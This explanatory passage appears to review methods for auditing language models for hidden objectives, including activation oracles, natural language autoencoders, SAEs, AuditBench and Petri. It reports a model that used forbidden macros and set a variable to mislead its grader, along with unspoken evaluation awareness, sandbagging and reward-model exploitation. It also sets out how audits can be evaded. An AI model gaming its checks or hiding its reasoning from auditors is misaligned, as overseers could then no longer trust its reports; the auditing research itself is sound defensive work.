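With an SAE, the auditor must work out what a feature means from example texts. Activation oracles skip this step by training a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model. They run the target on some text and record its activations at one layer. Then they write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with one placeholder in front of it for each recorded activation. While the oracle processes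 the question, they add each recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $v$, and the factor $\|h\|$ gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model was following, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded. None of the training activations come from a model with a secret, so in an audit the oracle has to generalise to one that has.

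Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the three secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. The oracle beat every earlier white-box tool, including SAEs, on all three. When the auditor demanded the secret word, the oracle found it 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. But simple methods are hard to beat on these models. The logit lens had done far better when the auditor asked for a hint instead. The oracle scored 59 on the coded instruction, well below the score from having the target write the user's turn.

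They also gave the oracle to an agent auditing six models that had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The oracle received an open-ended question and the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. The agent typically identified the subject of the bad advice, as it did when using Minder and colleagues' activation subtraction method. That method involved adjusting a steering strength, while the oracle needed no tuning for the task. Both did slightly better than black-box methods.

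An oracle might reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it would add nothing to reading the transcript. To test for this problem, called text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. In the open models, it named attributes such as a favourite food correctly about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained copy. So the oracle can recover some knowledge that is missing from the text, though not very reliably.

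The oracle also answers when it has little evidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*, compared five ways of estimating how much to trust an answer. If the auditor can list the possible secrets, scoring each candidate works best. Otherwise, the best measure is how often twenty sampled answers agree. An auditor looking for an unknown objective will usually need the sampling method, which requires generating twenty answers to each question instead of one.

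### Turning an activation into a paragraph and back

An oracle's answer also depends on the question. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which take no question. Like an SAE, an NLA is trained to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed version is a few paragraphs of English.

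It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the target. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description, and the reconstructor $R$ reads only the description and tries to reproduce $h$. Training makes the following error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \| h - R(V(h)) \|^2 \,\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Copies of the target write nonsense when they first receive an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model would need to track in a text. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

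The error term doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code. False details are a bigger problem. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

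A description can also be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being a good account of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites tests by Chalnev, who independently built a similar system. His descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

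Other results suggest that NLAs extract information that the text alone does not supply. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was better at inferring hidden attributes, such as the native language of someone writing in English, from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. A stronger model might have got more from the text.

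*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a cleaner test, using copies of four base models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained only on the original model named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The input text was the same for all three secrets, so text inversion can't explain the different answers.

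### The 2025 game again, without the planted documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran the experiment that the original auditing game had left out. They trained an NLA and an SAE for the same target model on ordinary text without the planted documents. The comparison is not quite even because the NLA starts as a copy of the target, which had learned from those documents. The researchers gave an investigator agent different combinations of four tools: conversation, training-data search, the SAE and the NLA. A run succeeded if the agent established that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

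In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not see the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study.

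The SAE did not reliably help the agent with any combination of tools. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for errors in reward models. This is the clearest evidence against the discovery argument in an actual audit, because the agent needed a concept it had not thought of and the SAE did not supply it. In the open replication, a generic SAE did have a feature linking the habits, but the people who recognised it already had the list of errors.

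Text search was still the simplest method that worked. When agents could search only the pretraining data, many searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost at once. The NLA did not help them and was nearly a distraction. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they expected the fault to be there and looked there first. In that setting, the NLA improved their results.

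There are reasons for some caution about the win rate without training data. Most runs still failed, so an auditor would again have to pick out the few correct reports. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work with sparse features had located the concept of reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer described individual habits but never reward models, and a blind auditor would not know which layer to choose. The test also did not include a tool like AuditBench's scaffolded text completion. With plain text completion, the same target had blamed reward-model errors in a similar share of samples, so that simpler method might have done as well.

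### Audits of released models

Anthropic has used NLAs before releasing two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, in which nobody had planted anything. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. On one such question, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first obvious cue, the word "vodka". Replacing it with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training questions into English and left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data. The odd behaviour was visible without the NLA, but the descriptions helped the researchers form a theory of its cause and decide what to search for.

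SAE features were more useful for tracing how a model reached an answer. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, which had been active since the question, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The logit lens, probes and plain-language descriptions do not show this chain of influence, though auditors need it only after they have found something to explain.

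In a more worrying case from the audit of Mythos Preview, a task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but the model used one and set a variable to record that it had not. A careful reader of the code could have caught this. The NLA descriptions also indicated that the model meant the variable to mislead whoever graded the task, which it never mentioned in its written output.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the best candidate for something that reading outputs had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each Opus 4.6 transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. They flagged 26 percent of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding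 benchmark, and less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually represents, so the researchers tested whether they changed as expected. The figures rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the test questions to sound more natural lowered the figures or left them unchanged. The steering direction was the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. A probe along that direction might detect evaluation awareness with far less compute, and the researchers accept that linear probes might be enough. They also accept that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test might work, but they prefer NLAs because the model could lie or notice clues it had missed the first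 time.

Anthropic also used simple contrasts of this kind in its system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, it derived directions for emotions by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt them. Steering towards positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones had the opposite effect.

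In an evaluation that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA descriptions did. The 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. Running the NLA on every token would avoid the sampling problem, but it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes need only a few simple operations per token, so an auditor could run them over the whole transcript and use the NLA only on the passages they flag.

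## What each method demands of an auditor outside the company

Anthropic's researchers could read Opus 4.6's activations at any token and search its training data. An outsider auditing the same model can only send it text. Each level of access in the table adds methods to those in the rows above it, except that an auditor may get the training data without the original model.

| Access | Methods it adds | What an outsider needs |
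|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Questions, varied prompts, automated audits such as Petri, comparing two models' answers | API fees |
| API with prefilling and raw completion | Prefilling, text completion, having the model write the user's turn | A provider that allows it |
| Downloadable weights | Probes, difference in means, steering, logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles, further training | A large enough graphics processor (GPU) |
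| Weights plus the original model | Subtracting activations or logits, SVD rank truncation, crosscoders | A developer that published both models |
| Weights plus the training data | Semantic search, reading SAE features on the target's own training texts | A developer that shares the data |

AuditBench's three best tools, which found the planted behaviour in 52 to 58 percent of runs, all belong in the second row, and none of them works through an ordinary chat window. Many providers of leading models now restrict or forbid prefilling, according to *Running Audits*, Meridian Labs' guide to the current version of Petri, which leaves prefilling off by default for this reason. An outsider auditing a closed model that blocks prefilling is in a similar position to team 4 in the 2025 game, which had only text to work with and failed. An auditor who can download the weights controls the input format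 and can use all of these methods.

### What the tools cost

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) itemises the cost of an automated audit that uses only text. The audit looks for factors that influence a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but that the model does not give as reasons. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors, such as religion. Another model writes versions of each application with more or less of the factor, and the software counts how often the audited model's decision changes. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and rarely mentioned religion in those decisions.

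Auditing seven models on three tasks cost $5,043 and found 52 such biases, or about $97 each. The cost per distinct bias was higher, because some of the 52 are the same bias in different words. Most of the money went to generating the audited models' answers, so the cost depends mainly on which model the auditor tests. Running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,487, compared with $31 for the open-weight Gemma 3 12B. For a new task with 1,000 inputs and 100 candidate factors, the researchers estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model.

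This method would miss most planted objectives because it needs a yes-or-no decision to flip, and a behavior like adding chocolate to a recipe doesn't provide one. Petri can detect a wider range of behaviors. The software is free, but a full default run covers more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* warns that it takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend".

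An auditor using white-box methods first needs hardware that can run the target model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fits on a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. A probe then adds almost no expense or computing time. AxBench's labelled examples cost less than a cent per concept, and once the activations were saved, Chanin ran a whole collection of probing tasks on an SAE in 5 to 15 minutes on one GPU.

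Training an SAE takes far more compute, though an outsider could still train one for a small model. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), an SAE for one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 116 GPU-hours (29 hours on four GPUs), and one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 352. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports about 26 GPU-hours for a crosscoder for two small models, including recording activations and training. A crosscoder for 8-billion-parameter models takes 2.5 to 3 times as many.

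The bill grows quickly when researchers want every layer of a larger model. DeepMind's first set of published SAEs, *Gemma Scope* (2024), contained more than 400 of them and took over 20 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The successor for Gemma 3 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind (2025). For a trillion-parameter model, even recording the activations is a problem. Goodfire takes 3 billion tokens as an example, and at 100 tokens per second these would need

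$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{100} = 3 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 347 \text{ days}$$

of continuous running. The company modified software built for serving models to many users, to reach the tens of thousands of tokens per second that it considers practical.

Reusing a published SAE avoids nearly all of this. Besides DeepMind's SAEs, Goodfire has published SAEs for two Llama models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for every layer of seven Qwen models. A published SAE may still fit the target poorly. Auditors usually want to examine the chat assistant, but the SAEs for six of the seven Qwen models were trained on the pretrained base model and can miss chat-specific features. Outsiders could once explore Goodfire's Llama features through its website and API without owning any hardware, but Goodfire has deprecated both, according to a February 2026 note on its *Mapping the Latent Space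 of Llama 3.3 70B*.

### Whether cheap methods need less expertise

The baselines are easier to run than SAEs. Petri starts with one command, while using an SAE means writing code to record activations at the right layer and working out what the features mean. But running a tool is a small part of an audit. AuditBench reports that its investigator agent, which had every tool set up for it, never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With the plain version of text completion, agents succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version exposed reliably.

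Knowing to ask many varied questions is a skill, but here a small language model supplied it. This helps outsiders, because someone else can build such a skill into free software. Interpreting the evidence is harder to automate. One AuditBench target grows steadily more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, yet the agents mistook it for flattery. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself. A person new to auditing could easily make the same mistake.

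Some audits need expertise outside AI. Wang and colleagues trained one model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. The disease is more common in women, so before calling the model biased, an auditor must know how much weight a good doctor would give to the patient's sex. The researchers measured the bias with two sets of medical cases that differed only in whether the trigger appeared. Writing such cases takes medical judgement, and an auditor would need the same judgement to build labelled data for a probe.

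*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) studied an auditor with few resources, a small Norwegian public-sector team that must compare models on its own hardware. In the paper's tool, SimpleAudit, one model questions the target and another grades the conversation. The tool reliably distinguished ordinary models from copies whose refusals had been disabled. But for ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The differences between models that the team wanted to report were only 5 to 20 points, so an auditor who ran the tool once might pick the wrong model.

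The choice of grader also matters. Of the failures GPT-5 graded severe, the smallest grader, with 4 billion parameters, graded 44 percent as minor or harmless. Graders with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10 percent, and GPT-5's own grades differed this much in 4 percent of cases.

How strong the questioning model should be depends on what the audit is for, and advice meant for one kind of audit can make another worse. Petri looks for faults that nobody has listed, so it benefits from a strong questioner, and Meridian Labs calls a weak one the most common cause of disappointing Petri audits. SimpleAudit ranks candidates on a fixed set of scenarios. In its tests, stronger questioners lowered the scores of safe and unsafe targets alike, which made them harder to tell apart.

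Targets may also notice that they are being tested. Anthropic now offers an add-on for Petri called Dish, which runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in actual use. Outsiders often have neither. Meridian Labs also warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

### One outsider with a published SAE

An independent researcher looked for SAE features linked to concealing a planted objective, using published materials and one rented H200 GPU. The materials were the open replication of the auditing-game model, the data used to train it not to disclose its objective, and Goodfire's SAE. The data contains 3,573 examples, each pairing a prompt with one reply that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher ran both replies through the model, averaged the activations over each reply, and compared all 65,536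 SAE features between the two groups. Forty-three features differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The run took 30 to 40 minutes, and the researcher used two commercial chatbots for help with the design and code.

The researcher ran three controls, on a different dataset, on whole conversations and on the original Llama model, but did not test a simpler baseline. A difference in means on the raw activations would have needed the same examples but no SAE. For some features, reading the replies might have been enough. One of the strongest features tends to activate on replies that open with praise for the question and then change the subject. When the original Llama, which was not trained to keep a secret, processed the same replies, the difference on this feature was half as large (0.020 against 0.040). Much of the signal therefore came from the wording.

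Another feature, number 33404, is better evidence for examining the model's internals. In the trained model, it was 0.017 more active on concealing replies, but in the original it showed almost no difference. The text was the same for both models, so the training must have caused the change. The researcher does not say what the feature represents.

The study also shows where an outsider's skill counts. With 65,536 features, the corrected threshold is

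$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

and one of the five features listed as passing it has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, about six times too high. The slip changes little here, but in a real audit it could send somebody after a false lead, and cheap computing does nothing to prevent it.

### Whether text can show that nothing is hidden

Regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objective, which is harder to supply than evidence that it has one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural testing cannot provide this evidence, mainly because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They reviewed 21 laws, frameworks and voluntary codes, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and concluded that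 none gives independent checkers the access they would need to verify every kind of claim.

Probability makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that each test has a chance $q$ of exposing a hidden objective, that the tests are independent, and that a model without one never fails. After $n$ clean tests, the odds that the model is hiding something are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1-q)^n$$

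Seth and Sankarapu's case is $q = 0$, where the odds never change. Someone who thinks prompting suffices can reply that no model so far has hidden a planted objective perfectly. The original auditing-game model revealed its objective 1.2 percent of the time when writing the user's turn, and at that rate 190 clean conversations would cut the odds to about a tenth of their starting value. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias. Aviation regulators also rely on testing, but Seth and Sankarapu respond that physics limits how an aircraft can fail.

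The reply is valid but limited, because nobody knows $q$ for an objective that arose by accident. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others, so the 190th clean conversation may add almost no evidence. In the sandbagging game, prompting could not distinguish the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

White-box tools also have a $q$, and it can be zero too, as for a lie probe when the model denies its objective by reflex. Seth and Sankarapu argue for giving auditors access to activations, but they say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose adding evidence from linear probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input to find which parts of the model matter. These methods are mostly baselines, and the paper cites SAEs mainly as a disappointment.

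It also relies on the 2025 auditing game, claiming that teams with interpretability tools outperformed the team without the training data, but the team that had the data and no SAE also won.

Their proposed pilot would have an outside checker reproduce the developer's evidence on secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed, within a fixed budget such as one day on one H100. They think this is feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for those above about 400 billion. However, the pilot covers only claims that a model reliably shows a specified behavior in a specified context, with examples to test the claim on. An objective that nobody has thought of has no such examples, so the pilot could not test the claim that first worried them.

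Seth and Sankarapu list results that would change their minds. One is that behavioural tests routinely catch hidden objectives before release. Another is that probes, patching and training comparisons are no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from ones that conceal their misalignment. AuditBench's ranking of tools comes closest to the second result, but the benchmark includes no harmless models, so auditors cannot use it to judge how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is harmless.

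Companies could let outside auditors prefill the model's responses and run raw completions. Neither requires exposing the weights, and together they would make the best of AuditBench's tools usable on a closed model.
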